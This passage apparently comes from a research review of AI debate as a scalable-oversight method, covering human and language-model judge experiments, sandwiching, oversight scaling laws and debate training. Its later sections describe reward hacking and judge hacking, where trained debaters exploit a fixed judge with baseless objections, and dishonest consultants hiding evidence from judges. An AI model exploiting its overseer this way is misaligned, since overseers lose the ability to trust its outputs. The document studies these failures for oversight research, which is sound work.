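Changing the rules after each failure was probably the right method at first. The early formats failed in ways that the participants could see, and a large controlled study would have measured a version of debate that the team was about to abandon. A single example is also enough to show that a dishonest strategy exists, but finding out how often it works, or whether a new rule stops it, requires counting. The team changed its judges, questions and rules within a few months and published no win rates, so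 it is impossible to say how much any one change helped. The team could have made the changes comparable without a large study by testing each new set of rules on the same few questions, with judges new to those questions, and recording who won.

The experiments also barely addressed the worry about biased judges. Both teams needed questions with clear right answers, and they used questions about film reviews and floating ice, subjects on which few people have strong moral or political views. They therefore had little chance to observe a judge who wanted the wrong answer to be true.

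## Reading-comprehension experiments with human judges, 2021 to 2024

OpenAI's physics debates produced rules but no win rates. Between 2021 and 2024, researchers at New York University (NYU), Anthropic, University College London and elsewhere asked human judges questions with known answers, mostly about long stories, and reported how often the judges were right. Debate did not help the judges in the first two experiments. In two later ones, judges were right about ten percentage points more often with debate than with a single adviser. Judges in the later experiments could not see the story, which may explain much of the difference between the earlier and later results.

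### Sandwiching and the story questions

In 2021 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching, a way to test oversight methods before AI systems outperform every expert. Researchers choose a task on which a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts, so the model is sandwiched between the two groups. The ordinary people then try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts or from anything the experts have written. The experts check the results only at the end.

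Bowman and colleagues illustrate the idea with Cotra's example of medical advice. A language model has learned from more medical research than any doctor could read, but also from outdated studies and amateur advice on social media. People without medical training try to make it give only sound advice, perhaps by accepting only answers that it gives consistently and supports with sensible evidence. Doctors then check whether this worked. If it failed, the group tries another method. The goal is a method that works the first time on a new task, because once a model outperforms every expert, nobody will be able to do the final check.

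Sandwiching needs questions that ordinary people often get wrong but that have undisputed answers. *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) is a set of multiple-choice questions about texts averaging about 5,000 tokens, most of them science fiction stories. People who had read the whole text wrote and checked the questions. Others could answer only half of them under a tight time limit, so skimming and keyword searches are often not enough. Humans scored 93.5% on the set, and the language models of the time scored 55.4%.

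Reading-comprehension questions suit these experiments because the expert doesn't need a degree. Someone who spends half an hour reading the story can usually answer the questions, and researchers can make someone else a non-expert by limiting their access to it.

### Two kinds of debate that did not help

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, tested a minimal form of debate, with one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. They hired 14 experienced freelance writers, who earned about $21 an hour, to write the arguments. Each argument was at most 500 characters and came with one to three short quotations from the story. Writers received 10 cents when a judge chose a right answer they had defended and 50 cents when a judge chose a wrong answer they had defended, because wrong answers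 are harder to defend.

The judges were 194 Mechanical Turk workers who had passed a reading test. They had 90 seconds with the story and earned 15 cents per question plus 40 cents for each right answer, or about $16 an hour for someone who is right 65% of the time. Some questions came with the story alone, some with the story and the quotations, and some with the arguments as well. Quotations helped, but adding arguments did not. On the largest group of questions, about half of the total, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the quotations, and 71.7% with the quotations and arguments. The order was the same for the other questions.

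Every ten extra words in an argument raised the chance that a judge would choose its answer by about 1.2 percentage points, and every extra quotation raised it by 4.2 points. Of the 91 judges who answered a survey, 21 had decided to ignore the arguments, some after finding them too misleading. This protected them from the liar, but they also lost any help the honest writer could have given.

Parrish and colleagues suspected the problem was that the two writers had worked separately and never answered each other. They added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). They also chose the judges more carefully, hiring 32 of 144 applicants from a freelancing website and keeping the best 16 after a trial run. These judges had up to five minutes for each judgement and could abstain. They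 could earn a bonus of up to 60 cents for a confident right answer and lose as much for a confident wrong one.

The counter-arguments made no clear difference. Judges who had read both rounds were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7% of the time, and abstained on the rest. With only the story and the quotations, they were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. The researchers then changed the bonuses so that judges could expect to earn more by abstaining unless they were at least 75% sure of an answer. After that, judges were wrong about equally often with the arguments (13.3%) and without them (13.7%). With 16 judges, the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit, but there was no sign of one in the results.

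Judges typically erred by being overconfident. Under the first set of bonuses, judges who read arguments were more often confidently wrong than judges who did not. Several said they had avoided abstaining because they disliked appearing indecisive. Poor writing probably did not cause the errors, because the researchers gave the arguments they reviewed an average score above seven out of ten. But some questions asked for an interpretation, such as the mood of a story, and both answers were defensible. Parrish and colleagues thought that such questions made reading comprehension especially hard to debate, and left open whether debate would help with highly technical tasks.

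### People working with an unreliable assistant

Parrish's judges could not ask the writers anything. In what they presented as a first demonstration of sandwiching, Bowman and colleagues let participants freely question a chat assistant, an Anthropic language model that often made mistakes but was not set up to deceive them. Half of the participants had five minutes to answer each question about a story, and the other half answered questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on subjects such as law and sociology, with no time limit.

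Surge AI recruited ten people and paid them at least $20 an hour, with no bonus for right answers. Each answered 100 questions with the assistant and then 100 without it. The researchers excluded the best performer from each group of five. One had scored 84% on the exam questions without help, and the other 89% on the story questions, apparently because they were unusually good at trivia and speed-reading. Sandwiching requires people who know less than the model, but excluding these two also removed the people the assistant was least likely to help.

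| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Assistant alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the assistant | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Weighted vote of four people with the assistant | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the assistant outperformed both people alone and the assistant alone. Participants learned to trust the assistant on single facts but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. On story questions, they asked it for quotations and searched the text to check them.

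Participants typically erred by accepting a false claim that sounded confident and plausible. One question asked which leadership style had produced the most work in a 1939 experiment. In separate conversations, a participant asked the assistant whether the answer was laissez-faire and whether it was authoritarian. The assistant firmly denied both, so the participant chose democratic. The right answer was authoritarian. Asking about each option separately was one of the participants' favourite ways to catch the assistant contradicting itself, but it failed here.

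The experiment was also easier than full sandwiching. Participants saw the right answer after every question, so they did not have to work out for themselves whether their methods were reliable. Bowman and colleagues concluded that the task was suitable for research but that simply chatting with a model was not good enough for high-stakes decisions.

### Hiding the story from the judge

Michael and colleagues returned to debate and changed several things at once. The judge could not see the story at all, but could ask questions after each round and decided when to end the debate. Debaters could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 of quotation. The website highlighted genuine quotations, so the judge knew those words were in the story.

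Nineteen people served as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates from NYU's debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal reasoning for six years. All were NYU employees paid by the hour regardless of their results, though leaderboards encouraged them to compete. They saw the right answer after each debate and met regularly to discuss what had gone wrong.

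Judges stated a probability for each answer, and their score was

log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × (number of extra rounds)

The judge's score is logarithmic, like the one OpenAI used for debaters. Before the penalty for extra rounds, a judge who is 90% sure scores −0.15 if right and −3.32 if wrong. A judge who says 50% scores −1 either way.

In one debate that the researchers chose as an illustration, two debaters disagreed about why Pashkov, a Russian spy, had sold weapons to some Cubans. One argued that he wanted to use the Cubans as scapegoats, the other that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans. After the opening statements, the judge was 70% sure of the second answer. The first debater then quoted a passage in which Pashkov leaves an invoice taken from the Cubans in a stolen car, and another in which the invoice incriminates them. The judge noticed that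 the opponent had not disputed any of this and ended up 99% sure of the first answer, which was right. A judge who heard only a consultant on the same question did not reach the right answer.

Across the whole experiment, judges were right in 84% of 154 debates between people and 74% of 96 consultations with a person. When the language model GPT-4 played these roles, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultations, so debate showed no advantage. GPT-4 often repeated quotations and was bad at lying. Judges did better when it defended a wrong answer (87%) than a right one (74%), whereas human consultants defending wrong answers fooled the judge 40% of the time.

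The scores were less encouraging than the accuracy figures. Judges of human debates averaged −0.89. The averages in the other three conditions were between −1.16 and −1.24, so a judge who said 50% and stopped immediately would have beaten all three. Even in human debates, judges who were at least 95% sure were right only 88% of the time.

When judges of human debates were wrong, the honest debater had often failed to use important evidence (46% of errors), or the judge had missed a clear argument (38%). In a quarter of the errors, the judge had stopped after one round, before anyone could answer a lie. In consultations, the most common problem was that the judge never got the dishonest consultant to reveal the key evidence (52%). These percentages are based on only about 25 wrong verdicts in each condition.

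The ten-point advantage was also only just statistically significant (p = 0.04, or 0.049 after adjusting for differences between judges). The researchers did not assign people to conditions at random, and they added consultancy four months after the debates began. By then participants had more practice with debate, which may have favoured it.

### Language models as debaters

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, kept the hidden story but made the debaters more persuasive. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and the researchers used the one a language model rated most convincing. Debates lasted three rounds. Every debate and consultation had a 900-word limit to make the conditions comparable. A program marked quotations that matched the story exactly, and judges were to trust only those.

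A recruitment company supplied 30 human judges. After a training phase, the researchers kept 21, based on how often the judges agreed with one another and how well they explained their verdicts. The researchers made this selection without using the right answers, which was sensible because developers would not have them when choosing judges for harder questions. The judges then spent five weeks on practice batches before the main test, which covered 47 questions and produced 953 judgements.

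Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy. In another test, judges who saw only the question and two possible answers were right 60% of the time. The result for human judges is firmer than NYU's, particularly for those who read finished transcripts (p = 0.001). Judges who could question the debaters after each round were no more accurate than those who only read. Language models acting as judges also did better with debate.

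These judges tended to be underconfident in debates. When the researchers discarded verdicts with less than 75% confidence, they kept 65% of the questions and accuracy rose to 94%. Combining several judges' verdicts, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to between 95% and 98%. Many errors must therefore have been specific to one judge or one debate, since combining verdicts does not correct misconceptions that the judges share.

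As at NYU, the honest debater was often at fault when a debate ended in a wrong verdict. In 67% of these cases it had chosen its quotations poorly, sometimes overlooking one that would have settled the question. In 25%, the judge had misread the debate or missed key evidence. In consultations, 74% of wrong verdicts involved a judge who could not get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. A judge who sees no contrary evidence cannot easily tell whether none exists or the consultant is hiding it.

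Picking the best of 16 arguments is a much weaker form of optimisation than training a debater on thousands of verdicts. Khan and colleagues also acknowledged that developers had trained these models in ways that favour honesty, so the results may not hold for models that are good at deception.

### How much of the gain came from hiding the text

A judge who has never seen the story can do little more than guess, so almost any genuine information helps. In Khan and colleagues' figures, judges were 28 points more accurate with debate than with no help. Consultancy accounted for 18 of those points, even though the consultant defended a wrong answer half of the time, and only the other ten depended on having an opponent. This split is rough because the judges without help answered different questions. Parrish's judges already had the story and the best quotations, so the arguments had to improve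 on both.

Much of the help judges got seems to have come from quotations. In Parrish's first experiment, quotations helped when arguments did not. When Khan and colleagues surveyed their judges, 13 of the 16 who replied said they relied mostly on quotations. The researchers also removed parts of the debate, though only with a language model as judge. It was most accurate when debaters could only quote and least accurate when they could only argue, because free argument gave the dishonest side more room to mislead. *L-Eval* (2023), which reused 202 of the story questions to test language models, reports that extracting paragraphs is enough to solve most of the questions. However, the two later debate studies tried to leave out questions that could be answered from a sentence or two.

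However, the number of quotations cannot explain why debate did better than consultancy. At NYU, judges saw more of the story in consultations (5.8%) than in debates (3.5%) but were right less often. An opponent adds the passage that a liar would prefer to leave out, which is the advantage debate's inventors had hoped for.

Michael and colleagues offered three explanations for succeeding where Parrish's experiments had failed: debates could continue for as long as the judge wanted, judges could ask questions, and judges could not skim the story. The London results weaken the first two. Judges there who read finished three-round debates and could not ask for more were right just as often as those who could ask questions. Hiding the story is therefore the most likely explanation, although the debates were also longer than Parrish's and the debaters were different. None of these studies showed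 the same debates to judges with and without the story, which would settle the question.

The distinction matters because future judges may lack skill rather than information. Suppose a judge has a complete 20-line proof and must decide whether it is correct. A verified quotation establishes only that line 12 is in the proof, which doesn't help a judge who can't tell whether line 12 follows from line 11. Debate might still work if the honest debater can reduce the mistake to simple arithmetic, as in OpenAI's quantum computing debate, but the story experiments provide no evidence of how often that is possible. Debates did not work reliably on OpenAI's physics questions, which were closer to this situation because no text was hidden and the judge didn't know the physics.

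Bowman's experiment suggests that having a source text to check also helps people know when to trust an answer. On the story questions, the assistant reduced the average gap between people's confidence and their accuracy from 17 points to 7. On the exam questions, where people had no source text, the gap grew from 6 points to 12, even though they got more answers right. The two tasks differed in other ways, so this is only weak evidence.

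The researchers had anticipated much of this criticism. Khan and colleagues wrote that their debaters differed from the judge only in access to information, and that future models may also be better at reasoning. They accepted that the method needs verified evidence, since a liar could otherwise invent a story in which the wrong answer is true. They argued that useful debates will have such evidence in other forms, such as experimental data in physics or simulators in mathematics. Michael and colleagues argued that hiding the text from the judge is a fair model of supervising a system that knows far more than the supervisor. They were less sure about knowledge that is hard to quote, such as an expert's intuition from many similar cases.

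These replies are convincing for tasks such as summarising a large archive, where the answer is in the documents and the supervisor has no time to read them. They are weaker for judging a research plan or a proof, where the supervisor may read everything and still not know whether the plan or proof is sound.

### The 2019 requirements and the researchers' backgrounds

The debate experiments met most of the nine requirements that Irving and Askell set for a good task. Michael and colleagues cited several of these requirements when describing the questions that future studies should use.

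| Requirement | Met? | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Known true answer | Mostly | NYU debaters rated the official answer as arguable or wrong about 13% of the time |
| Plausible false answer | Yes | Researchers used the wrong options that had tempted earlier readers |
| Debaters know more than the judge | Yes, if the story is hidden | Parrish's judges could skim the story |
| Complete proof too long for the debate | Mostly | Stories were far longer than debates, but one passage can settle some questions |
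| Judge can check some facts | Yes | Judges could rely on verified quotations |
| No "tells" | Mostly | Debates were in writing, but language models sometimes gave up when defending a wrong answer |
| Enough questions, judges and debaters | Partly | Khan and colleagues had only 200 usable questions, because they used each story only once |
| Known bias (optional) | No | In 91% of NYU debates, judges began between 45% and 55% sure |
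| Realistic task (ideally) | Partly | Answering questions about long documents is a real task, but the documents were old science fiction |

Few of the researchers seem to have come from the fields Irving and Askell wanted to recruit from. The papers list the researchers' universities, AI companies and AI safety organisations but not their disciplines, and most appeared at machine learning or language-processing conferences and workshops. Samuel Bowman, an author of all five studies and of the question set, trained in linguistics, as did Alicia Parrish, the first author of the two 2022 debate papers. Linguistics has its own tradition of experiments on how people understand language.

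Parrish's team used several methods familiar to experimental psychologists. They varied the order of the conditions, included easy questions to catch judges who were not paying attention, and surveyed people about their strategies. When the researchers learned from the survey that judges were reluctant to abstain, they changed the bonuses and assured the judges that they would not lose their jobs for abstaining often.

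## Language models replace human judges, from 2023

Khan and colleagues needed more than a thousand hours of paid work to collect 6,476 human verdicts. A few months later, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues ran a larger study of debate, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), with about 5 million calls to language models and no human judges. They used models to save money and run experiments faster.

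The judge in the 2018 digit test was also a program, but AI systems could not yet debate in words. By 2023 they could, and people could have judged the debates. Using language models as judges instead removed people from the experiments, and with them most of the work that Irving and Askell had wanted social scientists to do.

### What the substitution assumes

In the usual design, a strong model debates and a weaker model judges. The weaker model represents a person, and the strong one a future AI system that outperforms people. The results carry over to people only if the gap between the two models resembles the gap between people and that future system. The weaker model should make the same kinds of mistakes as people and respond to arguments as they do. It should also not have learned the answer already, which is harder to ensure for a model trained on much of the internet than for a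 volunteer.

### Model judges and hidden stories

The first experiments reused the QuALITY reading-comprehension questions and hid the story from the judge. Ansh Radhakrishnan's *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (2023) described a version in which copies of Claude 2, an Anthropic model, acted as both debaters and judge. Each debater wrote one argument without seeing its opponent's, because earlier models had struggled to engage with each other. Training rewarded each debater according to how strongly the judge preferred its answer, while the judge was trained on the correct answers.

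On 500 new questions, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% during training. A second judge, trained on the same questions without the arguments, stayed at about 67%. The first judge had therefore learned to use arguments better, rather than to guess which answers tend to be right. But stronger debaters did not clearly lead to more accurate verdicts, and training debaters can make debate more reliable only if they do. Radhakrishnan listed experiments with human judges among the next steps.

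Khan and colleagues used both kinds of judge. The results below are for their strongest language-model judge, GPT-4-Turbo, and for their human judges.

| | Human judges | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 88% | 76% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| No help | 60% | 48% |

Human and model judges both did best with debate and worst without help. Debate's advantage over consultancy was 22 points for the model but 10 for people. A researcher who tested only the model would have correctly concluded that debate works better, but would have overestimated its advantage for people by more than a factor of two.

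The language-model judge did badly in consultancy because it agreed with the consultant too often. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reports that the judge agreed with the most persuasive consultants over 90% of the time. A judge that always agrees with the consultant is right only half of the time.

Khan and colleagues also compared 20 debaters of different strengths, which they ranked by how often each beat the others. Unlike Radhakrishnan, they found that more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts. More persuasive consultants had the opposite effect.

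Arnesen and colleagues tested whether this pattern would hold when the debaters and consultants were trained. Their judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which they trained on the human verdicts from the NYU and London experiments to make it less easily persuaded, since it had otherwise agreed with consultants 72% of the time. The debaters were copies of Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, so the judge's only disadvantage was that it could not see the story. Training the debaters to win raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points, while training consultants to persuade the judge did not raise it.

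Their most informative result came from two new versions of consultancy. Averaged over the course of training, the judge's accuracy was:

- 68% with one consultant
- 72% when the researchers averaged its verdicts on two consultants, one for each answer
- 75% when it read both consultants' arguments side by side
- 77% with debate, where each side could also reply to the other.

Seven of debate's nine extra points therefore came from hearing both sides and comparing them, and at most two from the replies. Debates without any replies were just as accurate. The debaters either refuted each other poorly or did so in ways that did not help the judge, although Irving and colleagues had expected debate to work because an opponent can refute a lie. Training did teach the debaters to give more evidence, and by the end they quoted almost twice as many words from the story.

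### Tasks with nothing hidden

Kenton and colleagues tested whether debate still helps when the judge lacks skill rather than information. They took 128 questions from each of nine sets. Three sets had a source text that the judge could not see. In five others, on subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, nothing was hidden from the judge. The last set combined text with images. Gemini Pro 1.5, a Google model, argued both sides. The same model and three weaker ones served as judges, but only Gemini Pro 1.5 could read the images.

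Debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy on all types of task. The comparison with a judge who simply answers the question alone was much less favourable. When there was a hidden text, debate helped every judge except the weakest, but all of them did better still when they could read the text themselves. When nothing was hidden, the results depended on the judge:

| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone |
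|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Slightly better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | No clear difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 (same model as the debaters) | Worse |

Only one of the four judges improved, and only marginally, which is weak evidence that debate helps. These results strengthen the suspicion that the reading-comprehension experiments succeeded largely because the judges could not see the story.

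However, these results may partly reflect the choice of judge. Kenton and colleagues suspected that judging debates is unfamiliar to language models because developers train them mainly to answer questions directly. If so, people might have benefited from the same debates. Without human judges, researchers can't tell whether the problem lay in the debates or in the model judges.

Debate did better in a more realistic test, in which the AI system chose which answer to defend instead of being assigned one. Gemini Pro 1.5 chose correctly on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task. Judges that heard only from the consultant were about equally likely to accept its answer whether it was right or wrong. Judges that also heard from an opponent rejected wrong answers much more often, though they also rejected more right ones. This is probably better for training, because a judge that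 accepts every answer rewards an AI system for its mistakes.

### How far ahead the debaters can be

If weak models are to judge strong ones, it matters how wide the gap can become. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treated oversight as a contest between an overseer and a system trying to defeat it, and rated models with the Elo system from chess. The overseer's chance of winning is

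P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((S − O)/400))

where O and S are the ratings of the overseer and the system in that particular game. With equal ratings, each side wins half the time. An overseer 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time.

A model's rating in one game need not match its general ability, so Engels and colleagues estimated how the two are related in four games. They then considered a chain of oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees a stronger one still. Every step must succeed. Two steps that each succeed 72% of the time, for example, both succeed only about 52% of the time. When the strongest system was 400 points of general ability above the first overseer, the estimated chance of success with the best number of steps was:

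| Game | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a party game about finding a hidden killer | 13.5% |
| Finding deliberately planted flaws in computer code | 10.0% |
| A simulated attempt by an AI system to escape | 9.4% |

All four figures fell further for stronger systems. Encouragingly, in debate, more capable models were better judges but hardly more persuasive debaters. Part of debate's lead probably comes from its rules, since a judge choosing between two answers can be right half the time by guessing. The debaters had also not been trained to win, and the model assumes that they oppose each other rather than work together to deceive the judge.

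*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, published in May 2026 by Ethan Elasky and colleagues, examined when debate helps a weak judge. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle. The same model, acting as a critic, agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its solution without a critic. Nothing was hidden from the judge. The scores average how well the judge recognised correct solutions and how well it recognised incorrect ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

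| Debater and judge | Problems each solves alone | Change in judge's score with a critic |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 74% and 65% | +14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B (code) | 68% and 59% | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B (code) | 65% and 52% | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash (puzzles) | 63% and 13% | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | 61% and 29% | +15.7 |

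In the pairs where a critic helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better at this than the judge, and the judge did much less checking once a critic was present and tended to summarise its objections instead. The debater's lead in solving problems does not explain the difference, because it was almost identical in the first two pairs, at about nine points, but a critic helped only one of those judges.

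Where the critic helped, it mainly led judges to approve wrong solutions less often, lowering the rate by 7 to 10 points. Leaving out the later rounds of argument made no measurable difference, much as in Arnesen and colleagues' experiment.

Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and because both conditions failed in the same two pairs, the experiment cannot show which one matters more. After adding mathematics problems, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal described the result in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (June 2026) as a threshold of ability that the judge must exceed. Irving and Askell had guessed in 2019 that human judges face such a threshold. The experiments with models make the idea more plausible, but they do not show whether people are above the threshold.

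### Training against a language-model judge

Most of these studies tested debate without using the verdicts to train a model. Irving and colleagues had proposed debate as a training method, and a judge's mistakes matter much more in training. An AI system rewarded by a fixed model can learn to exploit that model's mistakes instead of doing the task better. Researchers call this reward hacking, or judge hacking when the exploited model is a judge.

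*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published by Google DeepMind in August 2026, tested whether an opponent prevents reward hacking. RLAIF, or "reinforcement learning from AI feedback", is human feedback training with a model in place of the human raters. The researchers trained a model related to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as a judge that stayed fixed throughout. One copy of the larger model, Alice, wrote a solution and another, Bob, criticised it. The judge gave eight independent verdicts on each debate. If six favoured Alice, her reward was 0.75 and Bob's was 0.25.

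Without Bob, the judge's approval kept rising while Alice's accuracy peaked and then fell. With Bob, her accuracy levelled off and stayed near its peak, which was also slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6%. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of the gap. Two points is a modest gain, and the statistical analysis treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent, which makes the difference look more certain than it is. The lasting accuracy matters more. Developers would use this method where they have no answer key, so they could not see accuracy falling and would not know when to stop.

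Debate also withstood mild sabotage. When the researchers instructed Alice to give wrong answers, training overrode the instruction and her accuracy recovered. They did not test a model that had learned to deceive in some deeper way.

Bob could still exploit the judge's weaknesses. In early runs without a limit on the length of his criticism, he soon won almost every debate this way, and the blog post that accompanied *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that Alice's accuracy collapsed. The researchers prevented this by limiting him to between 50 and 150 words, but a short limit may also stop an honest critic from explaining a subtle mistake. They concluded that judge hacking probably happens by default when developers train models to debate without such restrictions. Their paper also describes another team's experiment from around the same time, in which solutions became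 more accurate even as the critic learned to win with baseless objections.

Two further results suggest why this judge was easy to exploit. When the researchers trained on a fifth of the problems, the ability to win the judge's approval carried over to new problems more readily than mathematical skill did. They suggested that a judge may have the same weaknesses on every question, while each problem needs different mathematics. In a separate test, they rewarded Bob for leading the judge to the correct verdict. He learned to do this only slowly, although he could learn to recognise correct solutions himself. The judge's verdicts may have been too hard to change, or too erratic for Bob to learn from. Nobody has tested whether a human judge would have been easier to convince of the truth.

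In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment studied the same problem without training a model. It generated many solutions and selected those the judge rated highest. On programming and formal proof tasks, this selection could lower accuracy, and adding a critic counteracted the effect. Selecting the most effective criticisms made no clear further difference. The main experiment used only 28 questions. Selection can find only arguments that a model already produces, so the study probably understates the effect training could have.

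### The case for model judges

Replacing human judges with a language model can save a great deal of time and money. For each question, Arcadia Alignment generated 50 solutions, 50 criticisms of each solution and 20 replies to each criticism, which makes 50,000 complete debates. A language-model judge could score them all for about $3, while a person who spent one minute on each would need more than 800 hours.

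A model also makes experiments easier to repeat. Khan and colleagues gave their judge every debate twice, swapping the order of the answers to see whether it affected the verdict, whereas a person would remember the first reading. Researchers can also change one rule and rerun the experiment with an identical judge, which OpenAI could not do in its physics debates.

Training may leave little choice but to use model judges. One attempt at a long task can now run to millions of tokens, and the blog post about *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* argues that getting fast human judgements of such work is hopelessly impractical. It predicts that each generation of AI systems will supply the rewards for training the next, while people write the rules of debate and audit the results. On this view, the model is the real judge and does not need to resemble a person. Engels and colleagues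 even define scalable oversight as weaker AI systems supervising stronger ones.

This is a good reply to the complaint that models are poor imitations of people, but researchers still need to study people. Somebody has to decide whether the model's verdicts are right, and where there is no answer key, an auditor who reads a sample of debates is a human judge, with whatever biases human judges have. Using models as judges reduces the number of debates that people must judge and makes each of those human judgements more important.

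### The case against

As judges, language models make different mistakes from people. Khan and colleagues' human judges were underconfident in debates, but GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident. It sometimes reversed its verdict when the answers swapped places, and was more than 98% sure both times. Discarding uncertain verdicts worked well with the human judges, but it would work less well with a judge that is so often confident and wrong. Language-model judges also favoured longer arguments, even when those arguments were worse, and sometimes trusted quotations that the researchers had told them not to trust.

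Models may also have seen the questions, answers or source texts during their original training. A judge that remembers the story hidden from it will seem to have learned from the debate what it already knew. Researchers usually test for this by measuring how well the judge does without help. GPT-4-Turbo scored 48% unaided, no better than guessing, so it probably did not remember the answers. The 67% in Radhakrishnan's experiment is harder to interpret, because the judge may have known some of the stories or found some answers more plausible. Carro and colleagues designed their experiments to control for this problem, and for people who already know the answer.

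The judge and debater also often come from the same family of models. Their similar designs and training data may lead them to overlook the same errors, as *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* acknowledges. Quite different failures could arise when a person judges a much more capable AI system.

Arguments that persuade one judge may not persuade another. Arnesen and colleagues had a second model, GPT-4o, judge the debaters and consultants they had trained. The correlation between success with the two judges was 0.98 for the debaters but only 0.51 for the consultants, who seem to have learned partly what worked on one particular model. This is reassuring about debate, but both judges were language models, so it doesn't show that trained debates would affect people in the same way. Liu and colleagues' detective-story debates offer some direct evidence that persuasion can carry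 over from models to people, but Carro and colleagues found that debate corrected people's mistakes and not those of weaker models.

### What would show that a model is a fair stand-in

The simplest test is to give people and a model the same debates. Average accuracy is not enough, because two judges can be equally accurate and wrong about different questions. Simple agreement can mislead too. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites research in which strong models agreed with human preferences between chatbot answers more than 80% of the time. But suppose people are right about 88% of debates and a model about 76%, as in Khan and colleagues' experiment, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will still agree on

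0.88 × 0.76 + 0.12 × 0.24 ≈ 70%

of the debates. Only agreement well above that level would suggest that they make the same mistakes.

Khan and colleagues came closest to this test in the early experiments. They had GPT-4-Turbo judge the same transcripts as their human judges, and so found the difference in confidence. Arnesen and colleagues trained their judge on human verdicts, which made it more like a person, but they checked the trained debaters only against another model.

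Even if people and language models judge debates alike at first, they may not after debaters are trained to win over a model judge. The model's verdicts may become less reliable while people remain hard to fool, in which case experiments with model judges would exaggerate the danger. Or the debaters may learn arguments that mislead people while the model stays accurate, and the experiments would hide the danger. Radhakrishnan, Arnesen and colleagues, and the Google DeepMind researchers all trained debaters against a model, but none reported showing the resulting debates to people.

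That experiment would be fairly cheap. The DeepMind training runs produced debates about problems with known answers at every stage. If each verdict came from a different person, about 330 verdicts on early debates and 330 on late ones would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in human accuracy from 75% to 65%. Khan and colleagues collected almost ten times as many verdicts.

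## Whether debate corrects human judges who start out wrong

Judges in the story experiments began with almost no opinion, because the questions were about fictional events, such as why a spy sold some weapons. Real supervisors will often have opinions, and some of those will be wrong. Three studies from 2025 and 2026 tested people who already held beliefs about the subject or knew which answer an AI system preferred. In the two that used full debates, people became about seven to ten percentage points more accurate. Mistaken judges changed their minds no more often after a debate than after hearing a single adviser, but debate had an advantage because far fewer people gave up a correct answer.

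### Strong views about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, surveyed 650 Americans and chose 68 judges with opposing views about COVID-19. Half held mainstream scientific views. The other half, whom the researchers called skeptical, believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks do not work.

The judges assessed claims that experts had already checked against scientific papers, for example that homemade cloth masks are less effective than surgical ones. The researchers selected 121 claims using six criteria based largely on Irving and Askell's requirements for a good task. Each judge first gave an answer and a confidence rating, then spent three rounds questioning either two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o that argued for opposite answers or one copy acting as a consultant. The AI systems could cite web pages,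 including unreliable ones that supported the false answer, but judges could not read the sources.

Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultations. Debate's final advantage was 15 points among mainstream judges and 5 points among skeptical ones. The 5-point advantage could easily be due to chance (p = 0.2), and so could the difference between the two groups (p = 0.13), so it is unclear whether debate helps mainstream judges more. The conference version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds human judgements of climate claims and reports an advantage for debate of 4 to 10 points across COVID-19 and climate. Since the COVID-19 figure is 10, the climate figure was apparently about 4.

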